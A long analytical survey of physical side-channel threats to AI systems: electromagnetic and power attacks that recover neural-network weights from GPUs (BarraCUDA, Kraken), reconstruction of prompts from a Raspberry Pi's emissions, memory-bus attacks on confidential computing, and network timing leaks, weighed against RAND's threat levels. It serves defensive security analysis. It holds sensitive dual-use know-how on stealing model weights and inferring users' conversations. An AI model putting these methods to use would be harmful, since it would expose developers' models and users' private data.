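*SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on architecture, weights and inputs across microcontrollers, ordinary processors, FPGAs and GPUs. Later papers cite it for the limitation that most of these attacks assume the attacker knows how the software or hardware carries out the computation.

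Until BarraCUDA, attacks on GPUs had recovered only the architecture. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues measured the electromagnetic field around two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, which are small computers for products such as cameras and robots. Both ran EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network. On the Jetson Nano, the team extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers, using up to 20 million traces. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, they extracted 316 from the first layer, using 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million. Recording took ten days on the Nano and one day on the Orin Nano. Calculating each weight took another five or six minutes, though many of these calculations could run in parallel.

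Processing 16 pictures at once instead of one raised the number of traces needed on the Orin Nano to about 500,000. The increase was modest because a small GPU can run only a limited number of threads at a time, so the larger batch mostly made the computation take longer.

The attacker in BarraCUDA knows the network's architecture and has a second, identical module to study. Even with these advantages, Horvath and colleagues could not extract a full model, which has millions of parameters, though they thought a well-funded company or state could. They expected the method to extend to data-centre GPUs at a higher cost, but did not test it on one. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a tenant cannot do when the host's own staff handle the machines.

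### Kraken

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose units. Large networks, including language models, rely mostly on *Tensor Cores*, faster units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores. Its first target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, running a two-layer image network, and the attack recovered all 288 weights of the first layer.

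The researchers got more information from each trace in two ways. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and they modelled the power of a whole group instead of a single thread. They also combined several clues to a weight from the same trace, since a network applies the same weight to many parts of its input. In one example with three clues, the correct value of a weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

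The other experiment in Kraken targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta, running on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The team recorded the card's emissions from a metre away, through glass, collecting 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs. They used these to try to identify three weights, one from each of three matrices in the model's first layer. Each weight had 5,106 candidate values, and the correct values ranked first, fifth and twelfth for the three weights. A random ranking would place the correct value around 2,550th on average.

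| Attack | Chip | Clock speed | Weights targeted | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | up to 920 MHz | 9,564 parameters, 16-bit, two layers | up to 20 million |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | up to 625 MHz | 316, 8-bit, first layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Kraken, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | 920 MHz | 288, 8-bit, whole first layer | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
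| Kraken, one metre | RTX 4090 | 2,565 MHz | 3, 16-bit, first layer | 2 million |

Kraken's improvement over BarraCUDA is smaller than its paper's comparison suggests. The paper gives both 300,000 and 100,000 as the average number of traces Kraken needed, and contrasts them with the millions that BarraCUDA needed. But BarraCUDA also averaged 300,000 on the Orin Nano, and its largest numbers come from the older module. Kraken did, however, succeed on hardware that is more parallel and runs at a higher clock speed.

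Both of Kraken's experiments made the attacker's task easier. On the Orin Nano, the researchers controlled the network's inputs so that they could test one weight at a time. Without that control, they would have had to search about 4.3 billion combinations of four weights. On the RTX 4090, each result the chip stores combines eight weights, and the researchers assumed they already knew the other seven when recovering one. They estimated that without this assumption, the search for a single weight could involve up to 2^44 (about 17.6 trillion) combinations.

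Language models are also harder to attack because each token is represented by a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker cannot feed the first layer arbitrary numbers the way the researchers did with the image network. Horvath and colleagues conclude that such chosen-input attacks will not work against language models, and that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, which they did not attempt.

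They also argue that an attacker may not need the whole model. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, which trains only a small number of additional weights. An attacker who recognised the public model would need to recover only those, which would shorten the task considerably. But the three weights in the experiment belonged to the public model, and the team did not try to recover any LoRA weights.

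The number of tokens was much easier to observe. Each token's pass through the model's layers appeared as a separate block in the recorded signal, and the researchers could count from one to five tokens this way. Larger batches took longer, though not in proportion to their size.

Horvath and colleagues describe extracting a full model as still challenging, largely because of the computation needed to work out every weight. They write of the attack from a distance that "exploiting it is not yet practical".

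### From a few weights to a whole model

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a neural network CPA could recover if the attacker continued to the last layer. Three of the researchers had also worked on BarraCUDA and Kraken. Their simulated attacker had noiseless traces that gave the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running total. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal a full AES key, but 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly in the main target, an eight-layer image classifier with about 550,000 weights.

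One reason is rounding. In the 16-bit floating-point format, the numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart. If the running total is 10, the chip rounds the new total back to 10 whether the next product is 0.001 or, with a slightly different weight, 0.002. The chip handles identical bits in both cases, so even a perfect measurement cannot distinguish the two weights for that input. The problem gets worse as the chip adds more products, because the total tends to grow. For the second weight in a sum, the right value and its nearest neighbour gave the same total for about half of the inputs. For the last weights in long sums, this happened for nearly all inputs.

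The AES cipher scrambles its input so that every later value looks random, whereas a classifier gradually reduces a picture to a few categories. In the deeper layers, many activations are zero or take only a few distinct values, which makes it harder for CPA to tell candidates apart because it relies on varied values.

But a thief can often make do with an imperfect copy. Small errors tend to disappear in later rounding, or when the network sets negative numbers to zero, as many networks do between layers. Using 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues built a copy that classified about 84% of pictures correctly, matching the original. They then tried two larger image networks.

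| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so the large gap between their results suggests that depth is the main difficulty. Qaiss and colleagues found that the number of traces grew exponentially with the number of layers. The computing for the ResNet-18 attempt alone cost over $5,000. The attempt still recovered the early layers accurately, and starting from those layers and training the rest took much less data than training a new network to the same accuracy.

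Noise made the attack far harder. To set a realistic noise level, the team adjusted their simulation until it matched BarraCUDA's results. With 12.24 million traces and a network of random weights, the simulated attack then recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's, provided the attacker always knew the correct values of all earlier weights. When Qaiss and colleagues switched to a trained network and made the attacker rely on their own earlier guesses, recovery fell to 34% and 1.7%. BarraCUDA had also attacked a network with random weights, so its results probably overstate what the method would recover from a product in use.

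The simulation covers one method and 16-bit floating-point arithmetic. Qaiss and colleagues acknowledge that networks that use whole numbers might be easier targets, and both attacks on the Orin Nano involved 8-bit whole numbers. They did not simulate a language model, but they consider their techniques unlikely to scale to models as deep as GPT-3, which has 96 layers. They think better measurements and more traces probably will not be enough to extract a full model, and that attackers would need new techniques.

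### Recovering the input

When an attacker knows the weights and wants the input, the input is the unknown number in each multiplication. Weights stay fixed for millions of requests, but a user may send a prompt only once. The attacker then cannot average many traces of the same input and has to learn most of what they need in advance, as in a template attack.

The first inputs researchers recovered from power use were images. In 2018, Wei and colleagues used power templates to reconstruct the picture an FPGA was processing. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes several later attacks on FPGAs, including one that remotely recovered input data from an FPGA in the cloud.

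The Raspberry Pi experiment in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* extended this to text. The computer ran Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU. Each prompt asked the model to say only "hello" followed by one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues recorded about 2,400 electromagnetic traces per word while the model was choosing that word. They trained a classifier on 70% of the traces, and it identified the correct word in 97.2% of the test traces.

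A more ambitious version estimated the model's final activations, the 2,048 numbers from which it computes its token scores. Because the model's weights are public, the researchers could compute the scores from these estimates. For the 50 training words, the correct token ranked first among all 128,256 in 94.3% of cases. For 25 words not in the training data, the best version ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of cases, but never in the top five. For unfamiliar words, the attack therefore revealed something about the subject but not the word itself. An earlier version, for example, suggested "doctor" and "patient" when the actual word was "clinic".

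They then used the estimated activations to reconstruct the prompt, and got the sensitive word right in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. The errors included "influen" for "influenza" and "sleep" for "sadness". The reconstructions usually paraphrased the rest of the prompt. The prompts all had the same form and differed only in the word that the model was about to write, so the tests do not show that the method could recover a long or unfamiliar prompt.

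The experiment also kept the processor's speed fixed and used a signal from the device to mark when the relevant computation began. The researchers believe an attacker could work around both conditions. They expect GPUs to be harder to attack because they have higher clock speeds and work in parallel.

Kraken provides limited evidence that inputs can leak from a GPU. In a leakage test on the RTX 4090 with 50,000 traces, it compared a fixed input with random ones and found that the emissions differed throughout the recording of the model's first layer. The card was processing 32 copies of the same input at once, whereas a real service would mix different users' requests. Kraken did not try to recover any text.

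GATEBLEED used timing to infer whether a sentence was in a model's training data. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) did the same for pictures, using the power draw of two microcontrollers running small image classifiers. Their attack ranked a random training picture above a random picture from outside the training data between 58% and 91% of the time, depending on the network, the pictures and the chip. Chance would be 50%.

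The attack worked best on a network that had largely memorised its training data. The network classified 94% of its training pictures correctly but only 19% of new ones, which made the two groups easy to tell apart. Yet when Sanjaya and Mishra set the attack to wrongly flag no more than 1% of outside pictures, it identified only about a fifth of the training pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that the networks classified well, it identified between 1% and 3%. The attacker must also already have the picture and be able to run it through the device, so the method cannot reconstruct an unknown input.

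## What an insider can read without the power channel

Recovering weights from physical traces is slow even on a small GPU module, and an administrator at a cloud company would rarely have a reason to do it. On an ordinary rented server, the host's software can read the tenant's memory, which contains all of the model's exact weights.

### An ordinary rented server

A cloud customer typically rents a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares physical hardware with others. Software called the hypervisor sets up the virtual machine, assigns it memory and can stop it at any time. Security designs have traditionally treated the hypervisor as trusted, so older hardware did not prevent it from accessing a customer's memory (AMD, 2020).

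Ordinary processors compute on decrypted numbers, so a language model's prompts, replies, weights and activations are readable in the memory of the server and its accelerators even when the disks and network traffic are encrypted.

NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes other ways to reach a tenant's data. Servers in large data centres normally have a second, small computer on the motherboard for remote maintenance, and a technician who logs into it has full access to the server. Engineers testing new hardware commonly use devices that record the traffic between a processor and an accelerator.

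An insider who copies the memory gets the exact text, activations and weights, and can work out the architecture and token counts from them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, focused its study of AI security on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training. It cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief also needs enough computing power and the architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal. RAND considers the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because a leading model takes up terabytes and a copy that large is easier to notice. An administrator might therefore find it harder to get the weights out of the building than to read them.

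Power readings still offer something to employees who can reach a meter but not the memory, such as an electrician without a login.

### Keeping the host's software out

Confidential computing is meant to let a tenant use a machine without trusting the people who run it. In 2016 AMD introduced Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which gives each virtual machine its own AES key. The processor generates the key and stores it where software cannot read it. It encrypts the virtual machine's data when writing to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, so a hypervisor that reads this memory sees only ciphertext. In 2017 AMD extended the encryption to the processor's registers, which the hypervisor could otherwise see whenever it paused the virtual machine.

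A hypervisor can still interfere with data it cannot read. For example, it could save an encrypted page of memory and put it back later, so that the virtual machine works with old data. AMD's next version, SEV-SNP, keeps a table of who owns each 4-kilobyte page and lets only the owner write to it. AMD designed the earlier versions for a hypervisor that was benign but had security flaws, whereas it designed SEV-SNP for a malicious one that may work with other software on the machine.

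Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), also gives each virtual machine its own key. It attaches a short check code to every piece of stored data and terminates the virtual machine if a code doesn't match. Intel's white paper on TDX lists the platform's administrator among the parties a protected virtual machine does not trust.

A GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory, so with NVIDIA's H100 the virtual machine encrypts data with a key it shares only with the GPU and places the result in unprotected memory. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it internally, does the computation and encrypts the results before sending them back. In this confidential computing mode, the H100 also switches off its performance counters and debugging port, and limits what the maintenance computer can see to an anonymous "card health" level. NVIDIA reports only minimal slowdowns when serving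 Qwen 3.5, an open language model, with confidential computing on its newer Blackwell GPUs.

The tenant also needs a way to tell a protected machine from an unprotected one that the host has made to look the same. *Attestation* gives the tenant proof of what is running. According to Nertney, it works roughly like this for an H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the GPU and destroys all other copies of it.
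2. The tenant's virtual machine sends the GPU a fresh random number.
3. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and measurements of its hardware and software. The number proves that the host has not reused an old report.
4. A verification service checks the signature, makes sure that NVIDIA has not revoked the GPU's certificate, and compares the measurements with the expected values.

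Processors produce similar reports about the virtual machine. NVIDIA describes an arrangement for commercial models in which the developer distributes encrypted weights, and a separate authority releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation. The host can still switch the machine off or block its network connection, but it should never see the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory.

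Confidential computing encrypts data only outside the chip. Inside, the arithmetic units multiply unencrypted weights by unencrypted activations, and their power draw depends on those numbers just as it would without confidential computing. The host can still meter the electricity it supplies, even if it cannot read the chip's telemetry.

### What the vendors leave out

NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing covers infrastructure operators and privileged insiders only when they use the platform's normal controls, and it excludes "side channels, or physical attack". Marketing can make the protection sound broader, as when NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* promises that sensitive data is never exposed during processing, "not to the infrastructure operator, and not to any privileged insider".

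In its 2023 white paper on the H100, NVIDIA had set a more ambitious goal for defending against physical attacks. Tapping the connections to the GPU or to the server's memory was not supposed to reveal any data or code. The same paper placed "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope without defining which attacks counted as sophisticated.

In 2020, AMD said that SEV-SNP protects against someone who removes the memory chips and analyses them elsewhere, but not against someone who manipulates the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, while the machine is running. AMD's reason was that such attacks are very complex and require a lot of local access and resources. Singh (2021), in *Confidential Computing with AMD SEV-SNP*, a presentation for AMD, described the excluded attacks as "Attacking voltage/data buses while system is running", which comes close to naming power analysis.

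AMD also excluded *fingerprinting*, which means working out what software a virtual machine is running from the machine's behaviour. It argued that a customer's data is usually more sensitive than the choice of program. That is reasonable for a company that runs a standard database, but less convincing for an AI developer, whose new model architecture may be a trade secret.

Researchers later showed that a malicious hypervisor could spy on SEV-SNP virtual machines through the features that divide cache and memory bandwidth between customers. AMD called this out of scope too in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*. It advised programmers to write constant-time code and referred them to its guidance on timing and power side channels. Hertzbleed had shown that constant-time code alone does not stop leaks through power. More recently, AMD added "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations"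 to its feature list for the EPYC 9006 server processors, without giving details.

Intel claims that TDX gives some protection against attacks on the memory interface but states that it "does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks". The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* omits this qualification and summarizes TDX as protecting virtual machines "from the host and physical attacks". Google's review of TDX 1.5 treated a malicious host as the main threat and acknowledged side channels as a known risk, but it left out attacks that extract information from the pattern of memory accesses.

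### The memory-bus findings of 2025

In 2025 two attacks showed that someone with physical access to a running server's memory bus could defeat these protections. Battering RAM, developed at KU Leuven with the University of Birmingham, extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers with hardware that cost less than 50 euros. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, was a similar attack on Intel's SGX. Both worked on Intel processors that use DDR4, an older type of memory.

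The Georgia Tech and Purdue group then developed TEE.fail, an attack that extended its work to the DDR5 memory used in newer servers. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers had extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On some fully updated machines, these included the secret keys that sign attestation reports.

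Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the contents of one machine's memory. A tenant hands over the key to its weights after checking a signature, and anyone with the attestation key can produce a valid signature for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also used this to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing, so they could run AI workloads without protection while appearing to have it.

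TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, its privileged core. This requirement would stop a thief who only got into the building, but the host's own administrators control the kernel as part of their job. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) accepted that the attacks need physical access but wrote that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

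The vendors did not change their position. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Intel as saying that WireTap was "outside the scope of the boundary of protection" of its memory encryption, and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel recommended running servers in secure premises and choosing cloud providers with independent physical security. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its response to the attack of that name, confirmed that the newer Xeon processors were affected and that its earlier statement still applied. AMD also planned no mitigations, because physical attacks were outside its published threat model. It gave this answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to the Leuven-led team, and again in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

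Intel's advice is sensible if the tenant fears a lone employee, since a host with good physical security will watch its own staff. It does not help a tenant who distrusts the host as a company, because that company guards the building.

Tom's Hardware described Fabricked, an attack on SEV-SNP that researchers presented in 2026. It gave a malicious host full read and write access to a protected virtual machine's memory and let the host forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time, without physical access or any code inside the victim's virtual machine.

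*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an outside study of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, calls the technology a major step forward for secure AI but finds that it secures bulk data and "not always the context around it". For instance, the driver and the GPU encrypt the content of their messages to each other but leave some of the bookkeeping around them readable.

On the processors affected by the 2025 memory-bus attacks, an insider with hands-on access would learn far more from the memory bus than from the power supply. Those attacks recovered whole keys, while the published power and electromagnetic attacks on GPUs have recovered weights one at a time, under favourable conditions.

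### What the network gives away

An insider can learn something about users' conversations without access to the server. Chat services usually send a reply in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone along the route, including the host's network staff, can still see the size and timing of each packet, even when the server uses confidential computing.

Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collected three papers on side-channel leaks in February 2026. One of them, *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about a chosen sensitive topic from the encrypted traffic of 28 popular language models. For many of the models, every conversation the method flagged was about the topic, even though such conversations were rare in the traffic. It found only 5% to 20% of those conversations, so it suits an observer who wants a few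 reliable matches more than one who wants to catch everything.

Another paper, *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, relied on timing. Many services speed up their models with techniques that save more time on some texts than on others, so the pace of a reply depends on its content. On open-source systems, the researchers identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or programming, with over 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain specific messages apart or infer the user's language.

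The observer has to decide in advance which topics to look for, and does not get the text. *Whisper Leak* found that padding packets or sending several tokens together reduces the leak without removing it, and some providers have begun introducing countermeasures. Still, a network connection is currently a better source of information about what users are discussing than any published power measurement of a GPU.

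### How RAND ranks the threats

For its 2024 study of how to protect weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies. The study lists 38 ways to steal weights, of which seven involve unauthorised physical access, five involve recruiting or coercing people, and one is side-channel attacks. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but side channels were among the most disputed entries.

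RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker than the last. The table lists the measures from the first four levels that are most relevant to a host's insider.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Relevant measures that RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | The physical security of cloud providers' data centres |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, a log of visitors, encrypted transfer of weights |
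| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Strictly controlled access to weights, interfaces that make copying harder, regular sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing where available, a ban on devices near the weight storage, protection of that storage against the simplest attacks on its emissions |

Level 5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND addresses insiders one level before it addresses emissions, and it warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company that stops at level 2. Its level 4 measure against emissions covers the equipment that stores the weights.

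RAND wrote this report for AI companies, and by insiders it mainly means their own employees. It counts a cloud provider's guarded building as a protection, but the building protects only against outsiders, not the people who work there. The ranking still suggests that a developer should first spend money on restricting its own staff's access to the weights, and that it would gain little from worrying about the host's electricity meters before then.

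For the most demanding cases, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models at level 5. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect them with one-way links called *data diodes*, and prove mathematically that the critical components work as specified. RAND thinks such centres can be built today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them impractical for most other uses. Restricting physical access would make power analysis and every other attack that needs someone next to the machine harder.

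### Who has reason to worry about power

When a tenant rents an ordinary server, or a customer uses a model through the host's own interface, the host's software usually handles their data in readable form, so power use is not the main risk to that data.

If a tenant uses confidential computing on processors with no flaw like the one behind Fabricked, an administrator who works remotely sees only ciphertext in memory and has to rely on network traffic and whatever telemetry the hardware still reports. These can reveal the kind of work, the length of replies, the topic of some conversations and perhaps which public model is running. Such leaks matter much more to a developer who wants to keep a training run secret than to one who only needs to protect the weights.

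The power channel becomes more attractive to an insider who can open the server as vendors close off the memory bus. The accelerator already has less exposed wiring because NVIDIA puts the H100's memory in the same package as the chip. NVIDIA also encrypts the traffic that enters and leaves the package.

Large AI developers often rent whole machines. NVIDIA documents an arrangement for them in which the developer controls all the software, including the host system, and the infrastructure owner is outside the trust boundary. The owner's staff then have no ordinary login for reading memory, but they still run the building, its power supply and its cabling. A developer in this position that has valuable weights and does not fully trust the owner has the most reason to worry about power side channels.

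The risk also depends on whether the threat is a single employee or the whole company. An employee has to hide any measurement from colleagues, while a host that cooperates with an attacker can measure for as long as it needs. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations. Even the best-placed observer would have little published work to rely on, though, since no published power attack has so far recovered weights from a data-centre GPU.

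## Whether the cryptographic case carries over to clusters that serve frontier models

The lack of a published power attack on a data-centre GPU's weights does not prove that such an attack is impossible. The reason to expect one is an analogy with smart cards, and the analogy needs five premises:

1. An accelerator's power use depends on the operations it performs and the data it handles.
2. An insider can measure that power finely enough.
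3. The insider can predict the power that each candidate value would cost, because they know the inputs and the architecture.
4. The secret stays the same over many measurements.
5. Recovering the secret amounts to reading the system's internal activity.

The first four hold for a smart card that uses one key on thousands of known messages, and the fifth hardly matters because the attacker wants only the key. For an AI system, the answer depends on what the attacker wants to learn. A meter's measurements may be detailed enough to identify training but far too coarse to recover a prompt.

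### Power and data on an accelerator

An accelerator's power draw almost certainly depends on the data it processes. Bhalachandra and colleagues saw an A100 draw 67% more power for random matrices than for constant ones. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Gregersen and colleagues repeated some of their own A100 experiments on three other NVIDIA GPUs, including the newer H100, and Lucas and Juurlink had measured the effect in GPU arithmetic as early as 2016.

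These experiments changed whole matrices, each with about 268 million elements in Bhalachandra's case, whereas an attack on weights has to detect the effect of a single element. Horvath and colleagues tested something close to this in Kraken, on the RTX 4090. They compared traces in which one first-layer weight was fixed with traces in which it was random, and a leakage test detected the difference with 300,000 traces. Nobody has published the same test on a data-centre chip, but a single weight can evidently affect the emissions of a large modern GPU.

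Kocher and colleagues argue that averaging enough traces can isolate an extremely small correlation, however noisy the device is. Most of the disagreement about AI systems is over whether an observer could ever have enough traces of the right kind.

### What a meter can resolve

Telemetry is the easiest power measurement for an insider to get, but also the least detailed. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), NVIDIA's standard power reading is an average over one second, so it cannot show short stretches of token generation or the gaps between pieces of GPU work.

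A probe on the supply cable gives much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second from an H200, which was more than enough to distinguish training from inference. They had first tried 100 million readings a second and found that the signal lay mostly below 1 MHz. One oscillation at 1 MHz lasts a microsecond, and a GPU clocked at 1.92 GHz completes about 1,900 cycles in that time, so the supply current mostly reflects the combined effect of many cycles. The experiments that recovered weights from GPUs measured electromagnetic emissions instead, and all of them used small modules or a gaming card.

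Serving a frontier model makes fine measurement harder in several ways. One is batching, in which the chip multiplies the same weights by many users' numbers at once. Suppose 32 users' numbers contributed equally to a chip's data-dependent power, and the observer could predict only one user's share. The other 31 shares would be algorithmic noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) could not exceed 1/31, or about 0.03. With 128 users, the limit would be 1/127, or about 0.008.

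The penalty on a real chip can be smaller than this. In BarraCUDA, processing 16 pictures at once instead of one less than doubled the number of traces needed. Kraken's one-weight test also worked with a batch of 128, but all 128 requests were copies of the same input, so each copy added to the signal, whereas different users' requests would have added noise.

Splitting a model across chips limits what any one power measurement can reveal. A chip's power draw reflects the weights and activations on that chip, and a frontier model's hundreds of billions of weights or more are spread over many chips. A probe on one chip therefore captures a fraction of the model and of the work on any user's request. Even measurements of a single chip can be incomplete. On the Jetson Orin Nano, Horvath and colleagues found that each of the GPU's processing blocks leaked weights, but not necessarily all of the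 weights.

A building's total power draw hides the values that any single chip is processing, because so many chips contribute to it. If 10,000 accelerators each fluctuate independently by about 10 watts, their total fluctuates by about 1,000 watts. Fluctuations of that size would hide even the 159-watt gap between constant and random matrices on an A100, and one user's prompt changes the power far less.

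Training is the exception because its chips work in sync. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Meta reported that power use across the data centre fluctuated by tens of megawatts while it trained Llama 3.1 405B. A training run is easier to notice on a bigger cluster, even though a single request is harder to find.

### What the observer would have to know already

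Correlation power analysis (CPA) works only if the observer can calculate what the chip would do for each candidate value. To do this for a weight, the observer must know the architecture, the details of the arithmetic and the numbers that the weight multiplies.

The architecture is the easiest of these to obtain. If a tenant runs a public model, anyone who identifies the model can look up its architecture, and Chaudhuri and colleagues could tell public models apart using an A40's power and temperature readings. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) went further in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, extracting the architecture of neural networks from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, which they report doing from several metres away.

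Kraken's shortcut of recovering only the LoRA weights also works only if the base model is public. Horvath and colleagues note that for a proprietary model, the attacker would have to recover all the weights.

The arithmetic is less well documented. Horvath and colleagues found it unclear exactly how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores calculate their intermediate sums. Mohammadi and colleagues list other complications that cryptographic hardware mostly lacks, such as inputs of varying size, mixed number formats, compilers that rearrange the computation, and schedulers that change its timing.

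For a large, shared system, the hardest part is knowing each chip's inputs. A chip that holds a model's middle layers receives activations from another chip, and calculating those requires the prompt and every weight in the earlier layers. Errors in the recovered early weights therefore carry forward, as they did in the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues. Batching adds other users' data, so the observer would also have to know their prompts.

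Confidential computing gives an insider a reason to try power analysis, because it hides the weights, but it also hides the prompts.

Model weights are also much larger than a cryptographic key. An AES-128 key is 16 bytes, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, 125 billion times as much. Mohammadi and colleagues add that the leakage can differ from layer to layer, so what an observer learns about one layer may not apply to the next. A thief may be content with an imperfect copy, as Qaiss and colleagues showed, but even that requires a good estimate of most of the model.

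### Weights stay fixed and activations do not

Most of a language model's work is multiplying a weight w by an activation x. An observer could try to recover either number, but power analysis works very differently for the two.

The weight is the same in every request. If the observer knows how x varies, each new trace adds information about the same w. For n traces that each carry at most I bits,

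information about w ≤ n × I

The activation depends on the user's text, so the next request brings a new one. The n traces are then about n different secrets, and

information about each x ≤ I

At an SNR of 0.01, about 1,100 readings that involve the same one-byte weight would at best be enough to identify it. If each reading instead involves a different activation, it contains at most 0.0072 bits about that activation. Averaging the traces does not help, because the average reflects a mixture of activations that belongs to no particular user.

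Differential power analysis (DPA) relies on repetition, so in principle it carries over to weights but mostly not to activations. Even for weights, the repetition is imperfect. Horvath and colleagues found that a GPU does not always run the same group of threads in the same clock cycle, so the leakage appears at different times in different traces. The serving batch also keeps changing, so the same weight is applied to a different mix of users' data at every step.

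Some published experiments do get information about activations, despite the rule. One reason is that a network multiplies each activation by many weights, so a single request can provide several readings of the same number. Horvath and colleagues report that earlier researchers used this kind of repetition to recover a neural network's input images.

A second exception is that activations from different requests can resemble each other. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, Alhalawani and colleagues compared the final activations for 50 words in 17 differently worded prompts. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, averaged 0.82 for the same word in different prompts and 0.60 when both the word and the prompt differed. The attack in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* could therefore use a profile of each word to classify the traces one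 at a time.

Building the profile took many recordings. The classifier identified 66% of the words with 100 training traces per word and 89% with 250. The more general method, which estimated the activations and ranked the whole vocabulary, never found the right word with 250 traces per word but found it 65% of the time with 500. All of these results came from a Raspberry Pi's processor running one request, with the same model that the researchers had profiled.

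The recurrent state that Fu and colleagues studied depends on the user, like an activation, but a chip may read it many times, like a weight.

They measured such reads on an FPGA running at 10 MHz, with a single multiplier working on part of the recurrent state of a real model. Each invented person had two secrets, a "condition" and a "vault word", each with four possible values. For 64 people whose data they had not used for training, they used the power traces to identify the condition in 51 cases and the vault word in 42. When they replaced the private state with public data, those numbers fell to 18 and 15, about what guessing would give. The chip performed the same sequence of steps for everyone, so the difference came from the data alone.

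The experiment used about 3,200 recordings per person, all of the same stored state. It shows that a person's data can leak even when the schedule of operations is fixed, but the circuit was much smaller and slower than an accelerator.

Evidence that power use reveals a model's weights does not show that it also reveals the model's reasoning. Someone who had all of a model's weights could run it, but would still not know what it had computed in a stranger's conversation. If they also had the full text of that conversation, they could compute the activations themselves without measuring power. Only an observer who lacks the text or the weights would therefore need power measurements to follow the model's reasoning, and that observer is also the least able to predict what the chip will do.

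### From recovered numbers to internal activity

"Reading the system's internal activity" can mean anything from learning that a chip is training a model, or how many tokens it has produced, to following the steps by which the model reaches an answer. No published power attack has come close to the last of these, which would require activations from many layers and tokens and some way to interpret them.

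The most direct result again comes from the Raspberry Pi, but it concerned only the very end of a 16-layer network. The final activations contain much information about the next word but little about the steps that led to it. If the model were secret, they would have no obvious meaning to someone without its weights.

An observer may not need every activation, though. In a software test, Fu and colleagues gave a classifier the Hamming weights of 8,192 numbers from the recurrent state of a small Granite model, about 0.15% of the total. The classifier had to identify which of four private conditions a person had, and it was right 69% of the time in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for random guessing. With random errors added to the Hamming weights, typically of about two bits, it was right 37% to 42% of the time.

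That is good evidence that a small, rough sample of a model's internal numbers can reveal something personal. It is weaker evidence for "reading", because the classifier learned from labelled examples to choose among four preset answers, and it had direct access to numbers that someone taking physical measurements would first have to recover.

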